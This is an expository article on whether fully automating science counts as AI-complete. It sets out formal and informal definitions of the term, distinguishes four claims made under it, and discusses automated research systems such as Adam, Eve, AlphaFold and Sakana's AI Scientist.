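# How the meaning of "fully automating science" decides whether it is AI-complete

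## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

In artificial intelligence research, an AI-complete problem is one that people think is as hard as building a general AI, a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level. People can disagree about whether fully automating science is AI-complete even when they agree on every fact about AI, because they mean different things by automating science. Some mean automating the research function, which is the production of new, tested knowledge, from question to result, whoever or whatever does it. Others mean automating the scientific enterprise, which is everything that the people and institutions of science do, including funding, training, management, review and public communication. It is hard to argue that automating the research function requires a general AI, but automating the whole enterprise requires one almost by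 definition. The term "AI-complete" adds to the confusion because people use it for at least four different claims.

### A term from complexity theory

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose a salesman wants to know whether some round trip through fifty cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Searching through all the possible trips takes very long, but a computer can check a proposed trip in a moment by adding up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

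A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure g that turns every instance x of A into an instance g(x) of B, such that the answer to x is "yes" exactly when the answer to g(x) is "yes". A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. The traveling salesman problem is one of many NP-complete problems, and a fast method for any of them would be a fast method for all. This standard is demanding because it requires a class with a definite boundary and, for each new member, a written reduction that others can check.

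AI researchers borrowed the name from complexity theory in the 1980s but dropped most of its formal meaning. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper on what AI could do for diplomats, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term. He says it means that a problem is as hard as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. Erik Mueller made a stronger claim in his 1987 doctoral dissertation on programs that daydream. He wrote that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem and that anyone who solved any one problem in AI could solve all the others, but he offered no reduction to show this.

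By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. The entry defines an *AI-complete* problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, in other words one that is "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, all attempts "so far (1991)" had failed because of the amount of context these tasks seemed to require. The 2003 edition has the same sentence with the year changed.

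Stuart Shapiro's article in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, as summarized in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, gave reasons for calling certain problems AI-complete. Shapiro listed natural language, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. He argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". Such a system must hold that knowledge in some form, but it does not follow that it can use the knowledge for anything else. Shapiro's case for vision has a similar weakness, because it depends on a broad reading of "interpreting".

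*AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, defines the term as equivalence to creating a general AI, but adds that people mostly use it informally to convey how difficult a problem is.

### Attempts at a formal definition

Some researchers have tried to restore mathematical precision. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues were working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. They defined a hard AI problem as one that some fraction of humans can solve, that no current program solves often enough and fast enough, and that the AI community agrees is hard. The definition has exact thresholds for success, but as Yampolskiy observes, hardness depends on a consensus among researchers. A problem can also stop being hard under this definition when someone writes a better program.

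Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, classify problems by how much of the work a human does and how much a machine does. They use a variant of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Theorists often ask what a Turing machine could do with an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions instantly. In a human-assisted Turing machine, the oracle is a person. In the simplest version, the person can decide whether a string of symbols belongs to a particular set, for example whether a sentence is sarcastic, and each answer takes the same fixed amount of time. In other versions, each kind of question has its own answering time, a probability that the person answers correctly, or a payment that affects how well the person does. Shahaf and Amir wanted a common measure of progress for the whole field, where previously each problem had its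 own.

Yampolskiy built on this in 2012 and came closest to the pattern of NP-completeness. His human oracle is a function that takes one string of text or data and returns another. Behind it stands the union of all human minds, so that whatever any person can do, the oracle can do. (He also allows a weaker oracle that returns the average human answer.) A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

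- the human oracle can solve it;
- some polynomial-time procedure can convert every other problem that the oracle can solve into it.

His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in a text conversation. Any problem the oracle can solve has an input string and an output string, so a judge can pose the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. General question answering is also AI-complete, because a machine that answers every question at human level can supply the replies in a Turing test. So is speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. Chess does not qualify because a board position holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

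The proof is short because the judge in a Turing test may ask anything. So whether a problem meets Yampolskiy's second condition depends mostly on how open its input is, and much less on how hard the problem feels to people who work on it.

He calls problems AI-hard if they are at least as hard as the AI-complete ones but don't meet the first condition. His example is programming, because "Write a program to pass the Turing test" is a legitimate programming assignment, and when he was writing, nobody knew whether any human could complete it.

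### Why the definitions do not fit science

Both schemes need a problem with stated inputs and outputs, but people don't agree on what those are for science, as recent work on automating it shows. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes machines that originate hypotheses, deduce their consequences, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise defines full automation as closing the loop from hypothesis to experiment to analysis and back. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a longer process, from selecting a problem to applying the result. If a person gives a machine a question and the machine does the rest, it has automated discovery by the survey's definition but is only a "co-scientist" by the last paper's standard, because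 a human specified the problem.

One could stipulate that the input is a research question in words and the output is a written answer. Yampolskiy's first condition then fails, because humans may never be able to answer some questions. He also allows the people inside the oracle no help from computers except to convert file formats, and they have no instruments such as telescopes, so they couldn't answer many questions that scientists answered long ago. Science would then at best be AI-hard, like programming.

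Under the formal definition, whether fully automating science is AI-complete depends on which questions the description of science requires the machine to accept. If it must accept any question, someone could ask it how an average person would reply to a given remark, which is a fair question in psychology, and use its answers to pass a Turing test. A machine that accepts only questions about how yeast grows under different conditions can't be used this way, just as a chess program can't, because neither accepts questions about conversation.

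The analogy with NP also breaks down when it comes to checking answers. Problems belong to NP because their answers are quick to check. Mathematics is partly like this, since software can verify a formal proof. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* stresses that physical verification in the natural sciences is slow and partial, and itself needs interpretation.

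### Four claims under one label

Without a formal test, calling science AI-complete is an informal claim, and it is often unclear which one.

Calling the full automation of science AI-complete may be a requirement claim, meaning that nobody can do it without a general AI. The Jargon File makes a requirement claim about vision and language when it uses the word "presupposes". Mallery made one about language when he wrote that fully solving it requires fully solving the problem of AI. On this view, a program that translates a novel well has to know why a character blushes, and to know that it has to know nearly everything. Mallery still thought partial success was possible. He expected a series of ever better language programs that would need human helpers to reword less and less of the text.

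The conversion claim is that a system that fully automates science could become a general AI with little further work. Mueller made the same claim about every AI problem. The working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, on the website of the physicist Michael Nielsen, contain a counterexample. Suppose a program makes first-rate translations of difficult mathematics books and understands the mathematics deeply. It only translates, so nobody can ask it questions, and it does not prove theorems or propose new definitions. Its understanding might make those abilities easier to build, but somebody would have to show this case by case, and the notes conclude that no narrow problem is AI-complete. This is a strong objection to the conversion claim but not to the requirement claim, since the translator may well have needed all that understanding even if nobody can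 now use it for anything else.

According to the timing claim, automated science and general AI will arrive at about the same time. People often confuse this with conversion. A forecaster may be confident that nobody will build a perfect translator before the first general AI, yet doubt that a perfect translator would help much in building general AI. She would see a perfect translator as a sign that general AI was close or already here, but as a poor research target for reaching it. Two technologies can also arrive together without either depending on the other, for instance if both needed cheaper computing.

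The last claim is sufficiency, that a general AI would be enough to automate science fully. This is trivial for translation, because a system that can do all human cognitive work can do a translator's. It is less clear for science, because even a general AI that has read everything written about ageing must still wait for mice to grow old in experiments.

Two of these claims have counterparts in complexity theory. Conversion corresponds to the rule that every problem in the class reduces to the complete one, and sufficiency to the rule that the complete problem belongs to the class. Requirement, which is what most people seem to mean by "AI-complete", corresponds to neither rule. A proof by reduction shows what one could do with a solution, but not what one needs to find it. Borrowing the vocabulary of NP-completeness therefore makes the requirement claim sound better supported than it is.

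### What became of earlier candidates

Researchers have made such claims about other problems, and some of those problems have since been solved in whole or in part.

Chess was never formally called AI-complete, but early AI researchers chose to work on it because people who play it well seem highly intelligent. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Programs were good enough to play in tournaments by the 1960s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions on purpose-built hardware and could do nothing else. So chess did not require a general AI, and nobody turned Deep Blue into one.

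Vision, which both Shapiro and the Jargon File listed as AI-complete, is a more awkward case. Researchers made progress by dividing it into narrower tasks, none of which required general AI. In the 2010s, specialised neural networks learned to sort photographs into fixed categories about as accurately as people do. But *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* points out that a perfect image classifier need not be able to mark where each object begins and ends, and that a program that marks objects correctly in still pictures can lose track of them in video when one passes in front of another. The Jargon File's "Vision Problem" was to see as well as a human, and people can still argue over whether that includes understanding what is going on in a scene.

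The evidence from translation is mixed. Online services were translating many kinds of text adequately when hardly anyone thought general AI was near. Translating a novel well is harder, because the translator has to follow allusions and wordplay over hundreds of pages and guess what the reader will make of them. Large language models now come closest to doing this, and they are also the most general AI systems yet built. A defender of the requirement claim can say that good translation arrived only with breadth. A critic can answer that breadth was a by-product of training on all the available text, and that narrow services had already met most of the demand. The record so far probably can't settle this disagreement. It does count against Mueller's strong version of conversion, since nobody turned a translation service into a general AI with a short extra step.

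In both vision and translation, the label "AI-complete" applied to the unrestricted problem, but engineers solved restricted versions. Whether the prediction failed depends on which kind of problem one counts.

### What counts as a general AI

Definitions of general AI also differ, most of all over physical work. Yampolskiy's oracle only exchanges strings, so it does no physical work. A Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris, which proposed a scale of "levels of AGI" in 2023, also left physical tasks out of its definition. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which does not exclude manual labour. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a mostly physical test, in which the machine must walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee.

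A general AI that does only cognitive work could plan every experiment in a biology laboratory but carry out none of them, so it would not be sufficient to automate biology without robots or people to do the physical work. It would be sufficient in pure mathematics. If general AI must include physical skill, it is easier to argue that general AI is sufficient to automate science but harder to argue that it is required, because a fixed robotic line can run thousands of identical tests without being able to navigate an unfamiliar kitchen.

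"Human level" is also ambiguous, and Yampolskiy's two oracles represent the extremes. One is equal to the average person, so it could not do research at the frontier of physics. The other is equal to the union of all human minds, so it could do whatever cognitive work any scientist has ever done.

A few definitions of general AI decide the question in advance. In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett defines general AI as an artificial scientist. On that definition, a machine that fully automates research is a general AI, and the requirement and conversion claims hold without any evidence about machines. This is a permissible use of the term, but it leaves open whether such a machine could also teach a class or negotiate a laboratory's budget, as the ordinary sense of "general" would suggest.

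## Automating the research function

One can define the research function by the steps that lead from a question to a result, or by the result alone. A machine could meet one definition but not the other.

### The steps of research and its output

The steps are:

- finding out what people already know about a subject;
- choosing a question;
- forming hypotheses that might answer it;
- designing tests and running them;
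- analysing the results;
- reporting to peers in enough detail that they can check the work.

Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, reduces the list to question, hypothesis and verification, but adds that researchers rarely go through these steps once and in order. Planning a single experiment raises many small questions, each with its own guess and quick check, and an odd result can lead to an unrelated new question. Researchers also spend much of their working day on jobs that seem to have little to do with knowledge, such as buying chemicals, training animals and applying to ethics committees. A machine that works without people must do these jobs itself or stick to research that doesn't involve them.

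Takagi's working definition of research is the attempt to produce new knowledge for a particular society. If a machine discovered something that chemists have known since 1950, the discovery would be new to the machine but not to society. The knowledge must also be tested. A program that printed ten million conjectures, a few thousand of them true, would not have produced knowledge, because nobody could tell which ones to believe.

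A system automates the research function in a field if its results are new to the people who work in it, the results come with evidence that those people can check, and no person has done any of the intellectual work. It is easy to claim the last condition without meeting it. King suggests recording who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, dealt with failures, chose the analysis and interpreted the result. In his view, a technician can replace an empty reagent bottle without detracting from the machine's achievement, but an expert detracts from it by quietly repairing the machine's reasoning.

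Researchers disagree about one step on the list, choosing the question. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, proposes building AI systems that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050, and sets two goals. The first is a system that does research with a high degree of autonomy. The second is a system that also chooses topics strategically and can explain the value of its discoveries. This division implies that a machine could do research on topics that people choose for it. Takagi instead treats forming the question as an essential part of research. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls forming the question "categorically different" from solving problems, because it requires weighing theoretical importance, tractability, the needs of the field and the available resources, and nobody has a formula for that.

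Requiring a machine to pursue only its own goals would be odd, though, because the same requirement would disqualify most professional scientists. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a 2025 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, makes this argument by pointing out that voters elect representatives, who fund agencies, which pay scientists whose proposed problems they like. King draws a more useful line, on which the machine must find its own questions within a domain, but people can decide what the domain is, what the research is for and which risks are acceptable. He argues that choosing those larger objectives is a political and ethical decision.

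### A sealed institute

A hypothetical research institute has no people inside. It receives money every year and delivery of any materials it orders, and its founders have assigned it a field of study, the biology of soil fungi. Its machines read the literature, decide what to investigate and run the experiments. Every few weeks the institute sends out a report with the data and protocol attached. Other laboratories repeat the experiments and get the same results, some of which plant breeders find useful. But the institute can't do much else, such as teach an undergraduate, persuade a donor to pay for a new wing or manage a team of technicians.

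The institute has automated the research function for soil fungi, because it produces new, tested knowledge without any human contribution. It has not automated the scientific enterprise, since people outside it still raise the money and train the scientists who read its reports, and they decided that soil fungi deserved an institute.

Nobody has built such a place. *AutoResearch AI*, a survey published in May 2026, found that people still steered or checked most practical systems. But *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, an essay by Hector Zenil and Ross King for the OECD, describes one serious project with a similar aim. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg designed his Meta-Dendral program as part of the Viking missions to Mars, a planet so distant that a machine would have to do the science there. The computers of the time could not do this. If they could have,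 scientists on Earth would have judged the program by its findings about Mars, and it would not have mattered that the program couldn't give a lecture.

To report to its peers, the sealed institute only needs to be able to write something a competent reader can use, which doesn't require being able to teach. King thinks an AI scientist should be able to explain its discoveries, and he borrows a test from the AI pioneer Donald Michie. A machine passes if passing on what it has learned measurably improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone. In a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, volunteers could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned, without any tutoring. King would go further and have the machine adapt its explanations to each reader's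 background, which begins to resemble teaching, but the institute could report its results without doing this.

### The argument against the requirement claim

The sealed institute suggests an argument against the claim that automating science requires a general AI, at least for the research function:

1. Whether a system has automated the research function depends only on its output: new, tested knowledge to which no person has contributed.
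2. A system could produce that output while lacking some of the abilities that make up the full range of human cognitive work.
3. A system that lacks some of those abilities is not a general AI.
4. Therefore, automating the research function does not require a general AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is true by definition. The first premise is a decision about what to count, but a natural one. King writes that the aim is to make discoveries that survive experiment, replication or proof, not to imitate a scientist's conversation. Kitano goes further and hopes that machines will do science in ways that no human scientist does.

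The second premise therefore needs examining, because in one respect it is too easy to satisfy. If a general AI must be able to do everything, then a machine that can do everything except win over donors is not a general AI, and the argument succeeds on a technicality. A defender of the requirement claim could weaken it slightly and say that research needs something very close to a general AI. The thought experiment doesn't answer this reply, because it only stipulates that the institute lacks certain skills. A machine that can write a report to convince sceptical mycologists might already have most of the skills needed to write to a donor. The argument needs some reason to think that the gap between a research machine and a general AI could be wide.

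Zenil and King give two reasons why automating research may not require all of human intelligence. First, scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one "does not need to know about vegetables or politics or anything else". Second, although experiments may be noisy or hard to interpret, nature does not try to deceive anyone, whereas an AI system in business or war has to deal with people who do. If both points are right, a research machine can do without two large parts of human intelligence, broad knowledge of the world and the ability to see through other people.

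Zenil and King also ask whether Nobel-level research needs general AI. People once believed that world-class chess did, and were wrong. Zenil and King accept that a Nobel-level system would have to be far more general than a chess program, but say it is "not clear" that it would have to be as general as a general AI. This leaves the need for general AI unproved but does not rule it out.

The claim that research has a restricted scope is also weaker than it sounds. An institute for soil fungi, for example, would have to know a good deal about vegetables. King's 2026 survey makes the more careful claim that a system needs "principally" to understand the direct scientific context and can do without comprehensive knowledge of everything else. The OECD essay's list of what a machine must do to meet Kitano's challenge includes forming hypotheses that go beyond a restricted area. Restricted scope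 therefore describes most research better than it describes the very best.

Scientific papers, unlike natural phenomena, can be written to deceive. Kitano notes that published papers contain substantial errors, gaps and even fabrications, and King warns that an adversary could plant false papers to mislead a machine that learns from them. A human reader might distrust a particular laboratory or notice that an author stands to gain from a result. A machine without that social sense would have to repeat the experiments it relies on, which is slow and expensive but doesn't require understanding anyone's motives.

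### Whether choosing problems needs generality

A critic can accept that problems are narrow once stated but argue that stating them takes general intelligence. Many scientists believe that stating problems is the real work. Yanai and Lercher (2019), in *What is the question?*, write that scientists are mainly concerned with creating problems, although the public thinks they solve them. They open with the physicist Leonard Susskind's remarks on Stephen Hawking, who in 1976 raised a paradox about whether black holes destroy information. Hawking got the answer wrong, but his question led to a debate that lasted 25 years.

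Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, give the most detailed version of this objection. They divide science into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, somebody has already specified the inputs, the desired outputs and how to score the answer. The task is to find the best solution, which may take years of brilliant engineering. The hard problem is to write that specification, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must respect. Once a scientist has decided both, the hard problem becomes an easy one. It seldom stays easy, because work on the solution often reveals that the problem was the wrong one and the scientist has to change it.

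Their first example is STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that "discovered" oxygen. It starts with two premises from the 1770s. The chemist Georg Ernst Stahl's theory holds that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought metals lost on heating. Joseph Priestley's experiments suggest that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Substituting the first premise into the second gives the result that the calx consists of itself plus phlogiston plus the gas. Cancelling the calx on each side leaves phlogiston and the gas equal to nothing, which the program treats as an error. It lists four ways to balance the equation and picks the one that changes its other premises least, which is to add the gas to the mercury side of Stahl's equation, so that mercury combines with oxygen.

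Battleday and Gershman object that the programmers had already done the difficult part. Chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in chemical reactions, so they would not have written a gas into such an equation. The rule that nothing can equal something assumes that mass is conserved, but many chemists of the time believed substances could vanish. The programmers also chose two clear facts from many conflicting observations, including evidence that some metals did not gain weight on heating. Antoine Lavoisier had to include air in chemical reactions and start weighing everything, including gases, before anyone could state the problem that STAHLp solved.

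Their other examples are similar. AI Feynman, a program that finds formulas in tables of data, recovers Newton's law of gravitation from a table with columns for the force, two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. But the columns came from Newton's theory. He had to suppose that these quantities mattered and others didn't, and come up with the idea of a gravitational constant, which he expressed only implicitly, as a proportionality. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cut the typical error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, partly because its designers changed the question. Biologists had wanted to know how a protein folds, step by step, but the designers asked only for the final shape, because they had plenty of relevant data for that.

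Takagi's account suggests that a machine that picks its own questions must also be versatile at every later step of research. The experiments a project needs depend on its question. If people supply the question, they can also equip the machine to answer it, but a machine that picks its own must be ready for a great many possible experiments. Takagi considers this need for versatility one of the greatest barriers to autonomous research.

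Kitano answers the objection by arguing that a machine need not choose hypotheses well if it can try nearly all of them. Human scientists pursue hypotheses that look important, but a machine could generate and test as many as possible regardless of importance, and some would turn out to be major discoveries. He thinks this could even work better than good taste, because a great discovery may depend on several earlier results that look dull, and a scientist who pursues only promising leads will stop too early. He compares the objection to the early view that brute force could never master chess.

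Kitano admits that science differs from chess because the space of hypotheses has no definite limit, scientific data and descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing a hypothesis usually takes time and materials. He proposes starting with hypotheses of a single form, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. But then a human has specified the domain, which is what Battleday and Gershman mean by the hard problem. An exhaustive search can only cover hypotheses that someone can express in the available concepts, and before Lavoisier a search through the concepts of chemistry would have found no equation that included a gas. The sealed institute also has a budget, which limits how many hypotheses it can test. Brute force may replace judgement in choosing among well-formed hypotheses, but probably not in deciding what a well-formed hypothesis is.

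A better reply is that a skill can be very hard without being general. Battleday and Gershman estimate that most graduate students take two to five years to learn to pose worthwhile and achievable problems in their own field. They learn which phenomena matter, which explanations count and what the equipment can do, and this knowledge is largely specific to the field. An expert who is excellent at choosing problems about soil fungi may be unable to choose good ones in macroeconomics. A machine could also avoid much of the difficulty that Takagi describes by choosing questions that suit its equipment, as most laboratories do, because feasibility is part of what makes a question good.

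The critic can answer that graduate students already have a general intelligence, and that training only teaches them to apply it to fungi. James Clerk Maxwell overcame an obstacle in his theory of electromagnetism by thinking of the idle wheels between gears, so even a specialist's problem may require knowledge from far outside the specialty. Battleday and Gershman add that social and aesthetic judgements influence which problems scientists choose, and that scientists form these judgements together, in laboratory meetings and at conferences.

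Some evidence suggests that scientific tools distort this kind of judgement. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. The paper attributes the narrowing to AI drawing researchers towards questions with plenty of data and an easily measured answer. An institute with the same bias could produce correct results for years and miss everything important about fungi. But the analysis covered people choosing problems to suit their tools, so it is weak evidence of how well a machine could choose problems itself.

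Neither side can currently prove its case. Battleday and Gershman say that humans are the only system able to solve the hard problem "for now", and they propose building machines that learn to solve it, starting with something like a first-year graduate student. King also lists choosing important questions as a human strength, but describes such strengths as present tendencies that may change. Neither source says that the skill requires the full range of human cognitive work. The objection is much stronger against a machine that must rebuild the concepts of its field, as Lavoisier did, than against one that only has to find the next good question about, say, soil fungi, which is the kind of work most scientists do most of the time.

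### One field or every field

Soil fungi are a convenient choice for the thought experiment, and other fields give different results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* does not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where checking a formal proof takes seconds. In the search for new materials, one calculation takes hours and indicates only roughly whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months.

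*Airalogy* (2025), which describes a platform for recording research data, draws a similar contrast between computer science and laboratory biology. An experiment in computer science is often a program, so an AI system that can write code can run it. An AI system could propose hundreds of ways to edit the genes of mice, but when *Airalogy* appeared, no available robot could handle a live mouse skilfully enough to carry out the experiments. If general AI covers only cognitive work, making the AI more general would not automate these experiments, because the laboratory would still lack a capable robot.

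The social sciences are a more serious problem for the argument, because both of Zenil and King's reasons fail there. An economist who wants to know why families in a village borrow at ruinous rates may have to understand weddings, inheritance, religion and local politics, so her problem is not restricted in scope. Her subjects are not always honest either. They may hide income or tell her what they think she wants to hear. She has to win their trust and notice when an answer doesn't make sense, and these skills are closely related to the ones the sealed institute lacks. King expects automation to come more slowly to fields that depend on fieldwork or dealing with people.

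The requirement claim is much more plausible if "fully automating science" means automating every field. Takagi uses the term in roughly this sense, reserving it for a single agent that can do research in fields as different as history, mathematics and physics.

Automating every field does not require one machine that works in all of them. There could be a thousand sealed institutes, one for each field, and none of them would be a general AI. The institute that interviews villagers, for example, might be hopeless at number theory. One could call the whole collection a general AI, because its parts would together have an enormous range of abilities. But it might still fall short of the full range of human cognitive work, because studying an activity is different from being good at it. A musicologist need not be able to compose, and an institute that could fully explain why jokes are funny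 might never write a good one.

The weak point in this reply is that the list of fields keeps changing. Molecular biology, for example, did not exist in 1900. If people had to design a new institute for each new field, they would still be doing part of the work of science. King makes a similar point on a smaller scale when he says that a platform that needs months of expert programming for each new kind of test may be valuable but is not a general AI scientist. To do without people permanently, the thousand institutes would have to be able to design the next one, so at least one of them would have to do AI research.

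### When the field is AI research

A system that automates research in every field also automates AI research. One goal of AI research is to build a general AI, so it seems to follow that such a system could build one. Some people conclude from this that fully automating science is AI-complete.

The argument is good, but it supports the conversion claim, that a system able to fully automate science could become a general AI with little further work. Conversion is doubtful for most narrow systems, such as the program that only translates mathematics books. A system that automates AI research is an exception, because it would already be building AI systems with new abilities, which is the kind of work conversion requires.

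Even so, converting automated research into general AI depends on three conditions. The system must cover AI research, since one that studies only soil fungi could not build a general AI, however good its work was. General AI must also be within reach of the present kind of research, because a machine that does what human AI researchers do, only faster, will get there only if they eventually would have. Finally, "little further work" must mean little work for people, since the machines might need years of experiments and vast amounts of computing power.

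None of this supports the requirement claim, which is about what must exist before anyone can automate research. A system's ability to build a general AI does not show that the system must be one itself. The engineers who built Deep Blue, for example, could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. An automated laboratory that built a general AI without being one would be a counterexample to the requirement claim, because it would already have automated AI research. It may still be true that only a general AI could do AI research well enough, but showing that would take a separate argument about what AI research involves.

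Eric Drexler defended a similar combination of views in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He argued that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. He also argued that this path does not rely on the kind of general AI agent that earlier writers had imagined driving the process.

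A defender of the requirement claim could also argue that people count as generally intelligent partly because they can learn what they don't yet know. By the same reasoning, a system that could build a teacher whenever it needed one should count as able to teach, and a system that could build anything should count as a general AI from the start. This makes the requirement claim true of any system that automates AI research successfully enough, but only by treating what the system could build later as something it can do now. A medical school can turn a student into a surgeon in about ten years, but that doesn't help someone who has appendicitis today. Similarly, an automated AI laboratory that could build a teacher next year cannot teach a class now, even though it is already producing research results.

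## What research systems show about the need for generality

No machine has fully automated the research function, so none can serve as a counterexample to the requirement claim. But machines have done large parts of research since 2009. The early ones were specialised. Most of the strongest recent ones run on general models, which learn from a very wide range of text and other data and can attempt almost any task a user can describe. A general model may still fall well short of human level at some kinds of cognitive work, so it is not necessarily a general AI.

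### Adam and Eve

Adam was a laboratory robot that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast but did not know which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam used standard bioinformatics software to guess the genes for these "orphan" enzymes. It then picked yeast strains that each lacked a suspected gene, grew them with and without added nutrients, and measured whether they grew differently from normal yeast. It could start more than a thousand such experiments a day.

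*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed a statistical test at the 5% level. The literature already contained strong evidence for another six, which Adam had treated as open problems because its database was incomplete.

People chose the problem and gave Adam its concepts. They wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* credits two biologists there, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, with helping to build it and with designing the basic format of the experiments, including growth conditions. A technician topped up supplies and removed waste. People also checked some of the results by hand, purifying the proteins from three of the genes and confirming that all three catalyse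 the reaction Adam had assigned to them, which may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

The robot scientist Adam had information only about yeast metabolism, but once the team had set it up, it could form hypotheses, test them, interpret the results and repeat the cycle without any human thought. That cycle therefore does not require general AI, at least for simple hypotheses in a field that people have already described in logic. King and his colleagues admitted that the resulting knowledge was "of a modest kind".

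Their next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes yeast strains engineered to depend on either a parasite's enzyme or the human version. A promising compound stops the strains with the parasite's enzyme from growing, but not those with the human one. Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day. It could also learn an equation that predicts a compound's effect from its structure, and use that equation to decide what to test next.

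Eve is better evidence for automated testing than for automated reasoning. Its screening showed that TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In follow-up tests, the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human enzyme. But Eve found the compound's effect by screening a library of about 1,600 approved drugs and retesting the hits, without using its learning software. The team ran the learning cycle on the robot only a few times and judged its value mainly by simulation. In one simulated search, the cheapest strategy was to test between a third and a half of a library of 14,400 compounds. People defined the task, built the yeast strains and started some of the programs by hand.

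### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, automates a single step of research. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted protein shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

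A program that can only predict molecular structures produced results worth a Nobel Prize, which is relevant to whether Nobel-level research needs a general AI. But people first had to pose the problem and spend decades measuring the roughly 170,000 structures the program learned from.

In *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, heavy computation, difficult hardware and a goal that is partly a matter of taste. Predicting protein shapes largely avoids all four, but choosing a research question does not, because the inputs include colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements, and people disagree about what makes a question good. Musslick and colleagues say automation has mostly been confined to tasks with clear objectives. The success of specialised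 systems on those tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rest of research.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, covers many more steps of research. It runs on existing general models. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system proposes ideas and discards those that closely resemble published work. It then writes and runs code, keeps notes, plots the results and writes a paper. All its experiments run on a computer, so it needs no laboratory.

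The team submitted three papers written by its AI system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary papers would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it.

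People gave the system the workshop's theme and picked out its most promising work at each stage. They chose the final three papers by checking whether the idea fitted the theme, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues argue that selecting the work this way only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. They are right that the papers would have existed, but somebody still had to find out which ones rested on working code, and that is part of testing a result.

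*AutoResearch AI* therefore places the AI Scientist at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the machine does much of the work but people verify it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, found no end-to-end system that consistently met the standards of major conferences or journals. It reports that systems can generate a complete paper for as little as $15, but their ideas often look worse once implemented, and their code can run smoothly while carrying out the wrong algorithm.

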